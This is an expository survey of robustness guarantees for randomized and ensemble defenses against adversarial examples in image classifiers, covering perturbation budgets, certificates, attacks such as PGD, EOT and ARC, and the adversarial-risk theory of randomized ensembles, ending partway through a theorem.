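# Provable robustness guarantees for randomized and ensemble defenses against adversarial examples

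## Randomized and ensemble defenses, and what a guarantee states

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph, and the changes to its pixel values are often too faint for a person to see. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and found it often unclear which defenses improve robustness and which only defeat the attacks that people usually run.

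Some defenses use several models, randomness, or both. They take a vote among models, pick one model at random, switch models over time, or add random noise before predicting. These methods are meant to make attacks harder by requiring one altered input to fool several models, or by making it unpredictable which model will be used. Researchers have proved guarantees for a few of these defenses that hold for every attack within a stated limit, but the only evidence for many others is that the attacks tried so far have had little success.

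### What the attacker may do

A robustness guarantee covers a specified set of changes to an input x with correct label y. This perturbation set, S, contains every change δ the attacker may use, and the attack succeeds if some δ in S makes the classifier give x + δ a label other than y. Researchers normally choose S small enough that y remains the correct label for every x + δ. Otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

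Most work defines S by a measure of size and a budget ε. The l2 size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any coordinate. The l0 size is the number of coordinates that change, regardless of how much each one changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The usual l2 budget is 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 length of 1 is enough to move one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8.

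Guarantees stated in l2 and l-infinity distance are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, the usual l-infinity limit, gives a total change with an l2 norm of about 1.74. A proof that covers l2 changes up to 0.5 therefore leaves out most of the changes an l-infinity attacker can make within that limit.

Proofs in this field mostly assume a white-box attacker, whom Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe as having full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. For randomized defenses, the assumptions must also cover the random draw. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give the attacker unlimited queries and access to everything except the random draw, which the attacker can neither predict nor tamper with. If a defender uses a predictable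 random-number generator, that assumption fails and theorems that rely on it no longer apply.

### The defenses side by side

A voting ensemble runs all its trained models, called members, on the input and combines their outputs, so the same input always gets the same answer. Some versions count the members' votes, while others add up their numerical scores for each class and return the class with the highest total. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) define a deterministic ensemble in the second way in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

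A randomized ensemble picks one member at random for each prediction, with fixed probabilities, and returns that member's answer. Apart from any security benefit, it needs less computation than a combined ensemble because only one model runs. With four ResNet-18 networks as members, Dbouk and Shanbhag count 1.1 billion arithmetic operations per prediction for the randomized ensemble and 4.4 billion for the combined ensemble.

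A noise-injection classifier adds random noise to the input or weights of a single trained network, runs the network once, and returns the output. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues treat this as the same construction as drawing a member from an ensemble. Each value of the noise turns the network into a slightly different classifier, so adding noise amounts to drawing from an infinite ensemble.

A smoothed classifier applies the same random noise to the input as noise injection does, but returns the class that the underlying network, the base classifier, predicts most often under that noise. In the version of Cohen and colleagues, the noise is Gaussian. The smoothed classifier is deterministic even though its definition involves noise, because the most frequent class at a given input is fixed. Smoothing relates to noise injection as a voting ensemble relates to a randomized ensemble.

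Researchers use "moving-target defense", a term from computer security, for at least two kinds of defense. In *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017), the defender picks a network at random for every input, which makes the system a randomized ensemble. Other designs change the models themselves over time. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a fixed model as an easy target for repeated attacks, and regularly moves the decision function. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of models that the operator renews periodically, so that what an attacker has learned about them becomes outdated.

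Picking a model at random for each input can still protect against an attacker who knows the whole pool, as long as the draw stays secret. Renewing the pool adds protection only when the attacker's knowledge is out of date, so it adds none against a white-box attacker, whose knowledge is always current. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that even the random pick is vulnerable when there are only three to six known candidates, because an attacker may well find one change that misleads them all.

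### An example with three members

Suppose that, in a task with two classes, three members all classify an input correctly. Every harmful change in S fools exactly one member, and each member is fooled by some change. Dbouk and Shanbhag encode such a situation as a list of patterns with one digit per member, where 1 means "fooled". Here the list is 100, 010 and 001. This list determines how each defense performs at this input, however complicated the networks are.

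Suppose an ensemble has three models, each fooled by a different change to the input. If the defense uses only one model, an attacker can always defeat it by sending the change that fools that model. A majority vote withstands any of these changes, because the other two models still answer correctly. If the defense picks a model uniformly at random for each input, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/3, the chance of picking the model that the change fools.

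If one more change is allowed, with pattern 110, it fools the first two members together. Members are jointly vulnerable if the same allowed change can fool them all. The vote, which never failed before, now always fails because the majority is wrong. The random choice fails with probability 2/3, twice as often as before, but it is now the better of the two.

The defender can do better by changing the probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The joint change and the change that fools only the third member then each succeed half the time. No other choice of probabilities improves on this, because the success rates of those two changes always add up to 1. If a change with pattern 111 existed, neither voting nor any choice of probabilities would help.

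The same arithmetic applies to noise. If the base classifier is correct on at least two thirds of noise draws for every allowed change to the input, a noise-injection classifier fails with probability at most 1/3 and the smoothed classifier never fails. If the correct share drops to one third for some change, noise injection fails on that change with probability 2/3 and the smoothed classifier always fails on it.

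The voting argument holds only if the ensemble counts votes. If it adds scores instead, one fooled member can make the result wrong. For example, if two members each score the right class 1 point above the wrong class and the fooled member scores the wrong class 3 points above the right one, the wrong class has the higher total.

Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks of different design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked each with a simple gradient method. The attack built against the convolutional network fooled that network on 88.37% of images and the other two on 63.63% and 64.28%. These rates add up to 216%, so on average an attacked image fooled more than two of the three networks. This is far from the pattern 100, 010, 001, in which each attack fools only one network. Dbouk and Shanbhag also expect separate vulnerabilities to be hard to arrange in practice,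 because changes that fool one network tend to fool others.

### Five kinds of guarantee

Proofs about these defenses establish different kinds of statements, and the word "robust" alone does not identify which kind. The table lists what each statement bounds and the conditions under which it holds.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | What is random | What the attacker knows | Order of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
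| Certificate for one input | Whether any allowed change alters the prediction | Nothing | The whole classifier | Defender, then attacker |
| Bound per attempt | The chance that one submitted change gets a wrong answer | The draw of member or noise | Models and probabilities, not the draw | Defender, attacker, draw |
| Bound on adversarial risk | The worst such chance for each input, averaged over data | The input and the draw | The input, models and probabilities, not the draw | Defender, input, attacker, draw |
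| Game value | The success rate of the best attack on a list | The draw | The probabilities and the listed attacks | Defender, attacker, draw |
| Certificate from sampling | The same as the first row, with a small chance that the certificate is wrong | The samples behind the proof | The whole smoothed classifier | Defender, then attacker |

A certificate covers only one input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the condition as f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ in the perturbation set. This condition does not involve the true label, so a classifier can meet it by giving the same wrong answer across the whole set. In the first version of the example, the majority vote has a certificate. The random choice can have a weaker one, which guarantees that no allowed change raises its error probability above 1/3.

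That weaker type bounds only a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who sends the same altered input repeatedly. If the defense answers correctly with probability p and draws fresh randomness each time, it answers correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 2/3, the attacker has about a 98% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The vote returns the same answer on every try, so repeated attempts do not weaken its certificate.

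Adversarial risk takes the average over the data that the classifier will meet. For members with drawing probabilities p₁ to p_M it is

R = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ( p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_M e_M ) ],

where eᵢ is 1 if member i gets x + δ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The maximum sits outside the sum over members because the attacker has to settle on one δ before the draw. Let the attacker see the draw first and the maximum moves inside, with a separate δ for each member. In the example the random choice would then fail every time, just like a single member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare the favourable case, where the attacker can fool each member but not all at once, to the game of matching pennies.

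Suppose that no allowed change fools any member on 30% of inputs, that 50% of inputs follow the first pattern of the example, and that 20% follow the second, including the joint change. Each member alone has adversarial risk 0.7. The uniform random choice has risk 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.3, and the vote has risk 0.2. Swapping the last two shares reverses the order, giving 0.4 for the random choice and 0.5 for the vote. The average also doesn't show how errors are distributed across inputs. With the original shares, the vote is certain to fail on a fifth of inputs, whereas the random choice is not certain to fail on any input.

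A game value looks similar but is a much weaker guarantee. In Sengupta and colleagues' game, the defender first commits to switching probabilities, and the attacker, who can infer them by watching the system, responds with the best attack from a known set. The resulting guarantee covers only attacks in that set. If the set for the three members contains only changes that each fool one member, the value is 1/3, and the calculated value stays 1/3 even after an attacker finds the joint change and succeeds two times in three.

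The last kind arises because nobody can compute exactly how often a large network returns each class under noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate this from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, and their theorem turns the estimate into a certified radius, the largest change for which the certificate holds. An unlucky sample can produce a false certificate, so they cap that risk at 0.1% per input and let the procedure abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that cap allows up to ten false certificates on average. The chance of error comes from the sampling used in the proof, and the attacker has no influence over it. Li and colleagues require this of any probabilistic verification method by demanding that the risk of a false certificate stay below its cap for every input.

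### Measured accuracy and certified accuracy

The robust accuracy of a deterministic classifier is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of ordinary size, so researchers estimate an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the attacks they ran failed. It is an upper bound because a better attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate exists at a given radius. It is a lower bound because some inputs without a certificate may still be safe.

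The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The resulting accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so a different attack can lower it. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity changes up to 8/255, a model named MeanSparse kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A different attack lowered the same model's accuracy to 73.10%, behind a rival at 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models from the leaderboard, still lists MeanSparse at 75.28% and ranks it as the most robust.

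The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for pairs of networks with the same design. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on adversarial examples had a measured robust accuracy of 41.99% and a certified accuracy of roughly zero. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier proved nothing for any of the first ten images. A second network, trained to be easy to verify, had a measured robust accuracy of 36.69% and a certified accuracy of 35.84%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a one-point range, while the first network's could be almost anything up to 42%. But the second network was nearly twenty points less accurate on unaltered images.

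The best certified figure in their comparison at that budget is 40.39%, against 73.71% measured at the top of the leaderboard. These figures come from different models, so the gap reflects both differences in real robustness and the weakness of current proofs, in proportions not yet known. The gap also tends to grow with the budget. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studies networks that label every pixel of an image, finds that the gap between certified and attacked figures widens as ε increases, and attributes this to both looser proofs and attacks that overestimate robustness.

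Randomized defenses do not fit this scheme well. Croce and colleagues exclude them from the leaderboard, partly because randomness makes standard attacks less effective and partly because the answer can vary between runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. The natural replacement for that definition is 1 minus the adversarial risk, and the two bounds still apply. In the earlier three-member example with the joint change present, a tester whose attacks find only the changes that fool one member each would record a robust accuracy of 100% for the vote and 2/3 for the uniform random choice. The true values at that input are 0 and 1/3. A proof that no allowed change fools all three members would certify the 1/3 for the random choice but nothing for the vote.

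## Why surviving known attacks is not a guarantee

An attack on a trained model is a search through the perturbation set for a change that causes an error. Finding one proves that the model is not robust over that set, but for any classifier, a failed search doesn't show whether no such change exists or the search missed it. Randomized ensembles are also harder to attack because the quantity the attacker has to maximize provides almost no information to guide the search.

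### An error rate with no slope

The attacker wants the δ that maximizes the expected error p₁e₁ + … + p_M e_M. Each eᵢ is 0 or 1, so the sum takes at most 2^M values, one for each pattern of fooled members. As Perdomo and Singer (2019) explain in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, the members' predictions divide the input space into regions, and the expected error is constant within each. The gradient, which gives the direction of fastest increase, is therefore zero inside each region. It can't guide the attacker to a change that fools every member, even if one lies just across the border.

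Attackers therefore try to maximize a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises this loss and projects the result back into the perturbation set if it has left.

When a defense is randomized, each gradient an attacker computes reflects only one random draw, and the gradient from the next draw may point in a different direction. The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws before each step. A white-box attacker does not need to sample a randomized ensemble, because they can run every member and weight its gradient by the probability that the defense selects it.

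### Boosted Adversarial Training

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proposed Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which builds a randomized ensemble of two networks. The first network is trained adversarially, on adversarial examples computed against itself during training. The defender then attacks this network across the training set and trains the second network normally on the altered images. In the experiments, the first network answered with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2. The hope was that a change that worked against one network would fail against the other, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, a suitable mixture beats any single deterministic classifier.

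On CIFAR-10, with l-infinity changes up to 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The testing was careful for its time. The attack was adaptive, used the exact average over both members, and ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. Pinot and colleagues warned that the method had no certified accuracy and that "better attacks always exist".

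Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) rebuilt these ensembles and attacked them with a new algorithm, ARC. For a pair of small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.10% under the averaged-gradient attack but 40.71% under ARC. The adversarially trained first member alone kept 45.66% under ordinary PGD, so the ensemble was less robust than the network it started from. The three accuracies ranked in the same order for all five network designs and all four datasets tested. On ImageNet, with changes up to 4/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 35.92% under the averaged attack and 19.54% under ARC, while the single network kept 24.33%. Varying the probability of drawing each member showed that accuracy under ARC was highest when the first member was used every time.

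Simple arithmetic could have shown, before anyone designed a new attack, that the averaged attack overestimated the rebuilt ensembles' robustness. That attack used full knowledge of both networks and left accuracy at 61%. But the first member answered about 90% of the time, and running PGD on that member alone leaves it right on 45.66% of images. Even if the second member then got every image right, the ensemble's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 100, or about 51%.

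### How the average misleads the search

Suppose a defense picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and both classify an input correctly. The first fails once the input moves more than 1 unit east, the second once it moves more than 1 unit north. The attacker can move the input by an l2 distance of up to 1.2. Moving it due east fools the first classifier and gives an expected error of 1/2. But the gradient of the average loss points north-east, and a move of 1.2 units in that direction covers only 0.85 units east and 0.85 units north, so it fools neither classifier.

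A longer search would not help, because the attack has already found the maximum of its substitute loss. If each member's score is the distance to its line, the average cross-entropy is 0.62 at the harmless north-east point and only 0.56 at the harmful eastern one. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same thing in real networks. When they gave the averaged attack ten random restarts and kept the result with the highest loss, the measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%. Averaging is correct for the 0-or-1 errors themselves but not for a smooth loss that replaces them, as Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) point out in *Lattice Climber Attack*.

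Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaged attack is "inconsistent", meaning it can return a harmless change even when a harmful one exists and all members classify the original input correctly. Their proof uses two linear members that fail in exactly opposite directions. The two gradients cancel at the starting point, so the search never moves. A random start would almost surely escape this case, which makes the north-east case more worrying.

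ARC goes through the members one at a time, from most to least probable. At each one, it steps toward that member's decision boundary and keeps the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. In the example, it moves east or north and succeeds with probability 1/2. For linear members and two classes, ARC provably finds a harmful change if one exists and all members start out correct.

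ARC need not find the worst change. When the budget rises to 1.45, a small area appears in the north-east where both members fail. The averaged attack moves directly towards it, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that ARC can miss such an area when it is small. They varied the angle between two linear members and found that neither attack was better at every angle. Their own attack keeps a pool of members that the current change fools and tries to add others one at a time. In the linear, two-class case, it provably ends with a pool to which no other member can be added. A different pool could still have a higher total probability, and finding the worst change is NP-hard even for linear members. So the 40.71% that remained after ARC is itself only an upper bound on that ensemble's robustness.

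### Ensembles trained to disagree

The same geometry is also relevant to older defenses that train ensemble members to differ, so that a change made to fool one will not fool the rest. GAL (2019) trained members to have gradients that point in different directions. ADP (2019) made members differ in the probabilities they give to the classes they do not choose, and EMPIR (2020) combined members that compute at different numerical precision. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Tramèr and colleagues broke all three in 2020 with stronger adaptive attacks.

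Pushing gradients apart can make a defense look more robust without making it so. If the two failing directions in the example were only 60 degrees apart, the halfway move would cover 1.04 units toward each line and fool both members. At 90 degrees it fools neither, but each line is still the same distance from the input, so an attacker who targets one member still succeeds half the time.

DVERGE, a later method, trains each member on features that mislead the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks for CIFAR-10 and chose among them uniformly at random. Each network resisted changes made against its partners on about 87% of images and failed completely against changes made against itself, much like the ideal pattern 100, 010, 001. At 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged attack but only 14.88% under ARC. With three equally likely members, accuracy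 on any one image can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an average of 14.88% means that on at least 55% of the images a single altered version fooled all three networks. The 87% figure came from changes aimed at one network at a time, so it did not measure resistance to changes aimed at all three.

### Random pre-processing

Many defenses keep one network and randomize the input before it, for example by rotating, resizing or adding noise. Researchers had long assumed that breaking these defenses required EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five of them without this averaging. Earlier attackers had broken all five using EOT with 10 to 1,000 draws per step. Ordinary PGD, with its step size and number of steps retuned, still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, because the randomness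 was so weak that the attack averaged it out over its own steps. One of the five, which randomly resizes and pads the image, had come second in a 2017 defense competition. The original attack on it computed 30,000 gradients per image, but 200 were enough.

Stronger randomness slows the attack. With heavy Gaussian noise, EOT had a success rate of 40.3%, compared with 34.8% for plain PGD using the same number of gradient computations. But heavy randomness also badly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so designers fine-tune the network on randomized images until its answer depends less on the random draw. This fine-tuning weakens the protection, because if the answer did not depend on the draw at all, the defended network would behave exactly like the undefended one.

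Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a small model. The input is one number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other with standard deviation 1, and the classifier answers with its sign. The defense adds noise with mean 1. Retraining shifts the threshold to cancel that mean, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. For a budget of 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1, their formulas give these values:

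| Classifier | Right without attack | Share of those still right under attack | Right under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Vote over noise, retrained | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack. By that measure the noise helps, but the benefit shrinks to zero as retraining and voting restore accuracy. Measured over all inputs, the noise never helps here, because the defended classifier makes so many errors before any attack that it is less accurate under attack than the undefended one.

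Their experiments show the same loss of protection in real networks. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies several randomly chosen transformations to each image. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with up to six transformations per image, fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to close to 100%.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested three randomized pre-processing methods. Adaptive white-box attacks defeated all three, though more randomness forced the attacker to run more iterations or make larger changes to the input. The randomness was useful against attackers who did not know about the defense.

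### A recent defense and its two re-evaluations

The pattern has continued with *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Their defense feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from many of its layers, and combines them using CrossMax, which discounts overconfident layers and classes. Without adversarial training, they reported about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models.

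In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defense from its released code and measured 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. They then attacked a copy of the model that used a simple mean instead of CrossMax and applied the resulting perturbations to the real model, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. The test used only 100 images, so the last figure could be off by several points, but the drop in accuracy is far larger than that.

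AutoAttack had stopped at 61.8% against this defense, but *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found it very effective against a different randomized ensemble that had resisted plain PGD. A standard attack that is adequate for testing one randomized defense can therefore give badly misleading results on another.

Testers can also underestimate a defense's robustness. The first version of the re-evaluation put the defense's accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a bug in which each round of the attack measured its budget of 8/255 from the output of the previous round, so twenty rounds could move a pixel value by as much as 160/255. With the limit enforced, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. On the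 same dataset, the corrected attack by Zhang and colleagues leaves the released version with 13.6% accuracy. Fort could find the mistake because a claimed break, unlike a claim that no harmful change exists, comes with altered images whose distance from the originals anyone can measure.

### Is a proof too much to ask?

A defender could reasonably object that this standard is too high. Adversarial training has held up under years of attack, although verifiers can certify almost nothing about networks trained that way at the usual perturbation budget. Certificates also take a lot of computation and often cover only small changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the radii certified by smoothing are typically smaller than imperceptible changes. Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a defense now mainly requires applying known techniques rigorously, which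 suggests that a diligent tester can closely estimate a defense's true robustness.

The objection is mostly right for adversarial training, but adversarial training is credible because many groups have tried to break it and failed. A new randomized defense has no such history, and similar defenses have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adaptive attacks circumvented seven of nine defenses accepted at one 2018 conference, and then all thirteen that a later study examined. Dbouk and Shanbhag observe that most of those thirteen had already passed adaptive tests by their own designers. BAT had also passed its designers' adaptive tests, and BaRT was broken only after three years.

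Better testing makes surviving known attacks stronger evidence of robustness, but still not a guarantee. One check is to replace the last layer of the defended network so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then run the attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied this check to the original evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the attack passed only 60% of the time. This result showed that the attack was weak, but even a pass would not have shown that it was strong enough to test the real defense.

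A proof can be useful without establishing complete robustness. In the example with the eastern and northern lines, the input must move √2, or about 1.41 units, to cross both. The budget is 1.2, so no allowed change fools both members. The error probability at that input therefore cannot exceed 1/2 under any attack, whereas the averaged attack had given an estimate of zero.

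## The adversarial risk of a randomly chosen classifier

The bound of 1/2 for the eastern and northern lines is a special case of results that Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 for any randomized ensemble. They express the adversarial risk as a function of the probability of drawing each classifier, identify the probabilities that minimize it, and bound it from below and above when only each classifier's own risk is known.

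### Risk as a function of the probabilities

At a given input, a change with pattern 110 fools the first two members and so causes an error with probability p₁ + p₂. If U is the list of patterns that the attacker can produce at that input, the best attack succeeds with probability

max over u in U of ( u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + u_M p_M ).

The list depends on the members, the input and the perturbation set, but not on the probabilities. With M members there are at most 2^M patterns, so only finitely many different lists exist, and every input in the data has one of them. If a share s_k of the data has list U_k, the adversarial risk is

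R(p) = sum over k of s_k × [ max over u in U_k of ( u₁p₁ + … + u_M p_M ) ].

Each expression in round brackets is linear in the probabilities. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces and bends only upward where they meet. R is a sum of such functions with positive weights, so it is also convex and piecewise linear.

The argument makes no assumption about how the members work, so it holds for deep networks as well as linear classifiers. It also holds for any closed and bounded perturbation set, which Dbouk and Shanbhag stress because real attackers often don't limit the l2 or l-infinity norm of their perturbations.

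The risk is convex in the probabilities, so if no small adjustment of them lowers it, no larger one does. The risk is also made up of flat pieces, so at least one best choice of probabilities lies at a corner where pieces meet, and there are finitely many corners.

### When a second member helps

When the ensemble has two members, every input belongs to one of five groups. Let p be the probability of drawing the first member. The shares in the last column are invented for illustration.

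| Vulnerable members | Error probability | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both, but never jointly | The larger of p and 1 − p | 0.10 |
| Both, jointly | 1 | 0.35 |
| Only the first | p | 0.05 |
| Only the second | 1 − p | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.41 |

The first member alone has risk 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.50, and the second has 0.54. Suppose the defender starts with only the first member and moves a small probability t to the second. The risk falls by 0.10t on the first group and by 0.05t on the inputs where only the first member is vulnerable, and it rises by 0.09t where only the second is. The net change is −0.06t, so the total risk keeps falling until p reaches 1/2, where it is 0.47, lower than either member's. Beyond that point the second member is more probable, so the risk on the first group starts to rise again, and the total rises with it.

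Write a for the share of inputs where both members are vulnerable but never jointly, and R₁ and R₂ for the two risks. The same steps then give Dbouk and Shanbhag's two-member theorem. Drawing each member half the time is the unique best choice, and better than either member alone, exactly when a > |R₁ − R₂|. The risk is then

( R₁ + R₂ − a ) / 2,

which in the example is (0.50 + 0.54 − 0.10)/2 = 0.47. If the condition fails, the defender can do no better than to use the more robust member every time. With a second member at 0.62 and the same a, for instance, equal drawing would give 0.51, which is worse than the first member's 0.50.

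The theorem rules out a unique optimum that uses both classifiers but favours the stronger one, whatever the pair of classifiers or the data. Yet for BAT, the two-network defense that ARC broke, a sweep over the probabilities had shown a single best setting at 0.9 and 0.1. That peak must have come from an attack that missed harmful changes at some settings.

### The matching penny gap

In 2023, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved a more general relation that holds for any number of members, including the infinite ensembles created by noise injection. It uses two quantities at each input. V is the total probability of the members that can be fooled, even if each requires a different change. J is the largest total probability of members that a single change can fool. The difference V − J is called the matching penny gap, after the game in which a player wins only by guessing which side of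 a coin the opponent has chosen.

A member's risk is the share of inputs at which it is vulnerable. Averaging the members' risks with the drawing probabilities as weights therefore gives the same number as averaging V over the data. The attacker, who has to settle on one change before the draw, succeeds with probability J at each input, so the ensemble's risk is the average of J. Subtracting one average from the other gives

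risk of the randomized ensemble = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

In the two-member example, the members' average risk is 0.52. The gap is 1/2 on a tenth of the inputs and zero elsewhere, so it averages 0.05, and the ensemble's risk is 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.47, as before. For the three members from the beginning, drawn with equal probability, the gap is 2/3 when every change fools only one member. The gap falls to 1/3 if some change has pattern 110, and to zero if some change has pattern 111.

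The gap is never negative, so a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its members are on average. But the defender could instead use the best member alone, which is usually more robust than the average. The ensemble beats the best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk among them. With two equally probable members, this condition reduces to the two-member theorem.

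Two constructions in the same paper mark the extremes. The first has a single data point and infinitely many linear classifiers, all correct at that point. Each classifier's boundary just touches the ball of allowed changes at a different place. Each classifier has the worst possible risk, 1, because one change fools it. But no change fools two of them, so if the defender picks a classifier by drawing its boundary's direction uniformly at random, any particular change succeeds with probability zero and the ensemble has risk 0. This perfect protection depends on the exact budget. In two dimensions, an attacker with 1% more budget could fool about 4.5% of the classifiers with one change.

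The second construction uses classifiers with parallel boundaries. Suppose each member assigns a number to class 1 if it lies between −r and r, with a different r for each member. An attacker who moves a class 0 point into one member's interval also moves it into every wider interval. Whenever two members are vulnerable, they are therefore jointly vulnerable, so the gap is always zero and drawing at random gives exactly the average risk. Training a network several times, making it slightly more or less likely to predict one class each time, would give roughly this kind of ensemble.

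A less extreme example has four data points in the plane, one with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/6 each. The lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier on these points is 1/3, which two different classifiers reach. Choosing between those two with equal probability lowers the risk to 1/4, because at one of the points with probability 1/6, each classifier can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both. The mixture is therefore more robust than any linear classifier, but it is not more robust than every deterministic classifier. In tasks with two classes, some deterministic classifier built from the same members always does at least as well as the mixture.

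### Choosing the probabilities

With three members, the slope of the risk function can change only where two probabilities are equal or one equals the sum of the other two. These lines divide the set of possible choices into cells, and the risk is linear on each cell, so some corner of a cell is optimal. There are ten corners: each member alone, each pair at 1/2 and 1/2, each arrangement of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and all three at 1/3. The earlier choice of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 against the joint change is one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that all ten are needed, because each is the only best candidate for some data.

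The best probabilities at one input need not be the best for the data as a whole. Perdomo and Singer treat a single input as a zero-sum game between a learner who picks a classifier and an attacker who picks a change. Their algorithm starts from equal probabilities, finds the best attack, reduces the probability of each member that the attack fools, and repeats. The game's value is 1/3 at an input with only the separate changes and 1/2 at an input where the joint change also exists. In the earlier example, half of the inputs are of the first kind and a fifth are of the second, so a defender who could tune the probabilities to each input would have a risk of 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.27. If the defender has to use the same probabilities for every input, equal probabilities are the best of the ten candidates, with the risk of 0.30 calculated before. A real defender is closer to the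 second case, because the defense sees an image only after the attacker has changed it.

For more than three members, the number of corners grows too fast to list them all, so Dbouk and Shanbhag use a descent method called OSP (optimal sampling probability). It attacks every training input at the current probabilities and counts how often each member is wrong. These error rates give the direction in which the risk increases, so the method moves the probabilities the opposite way, towards members that the attack fooled less often, and adjusts them to add up to 1 again. The steps shrink over time, and the method keeps the best probabilities it has found.

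OSP provably converges to the lowest risk on the training set if the attack always finds the worst change at every input, but no efficient attack does that for large ensembles. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With four members and ten rounds, starting from equal probabilities, the theorem ensures only that the result is within about 0.74 of the optimum, even with the most favourable step size. Since the risk lies between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees almost nothing, so the method's practical value depends on how it performs in experiments.

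### What the members' risks alone determine

Often a defender knows each member's risk but not which changes the members share. Sort the risks so that R₁ is the smallest and R_M the largest. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for every choice of drawing probabilities,

min over k of ( R_k / k ) ≤ R(p) ≤ R_M.

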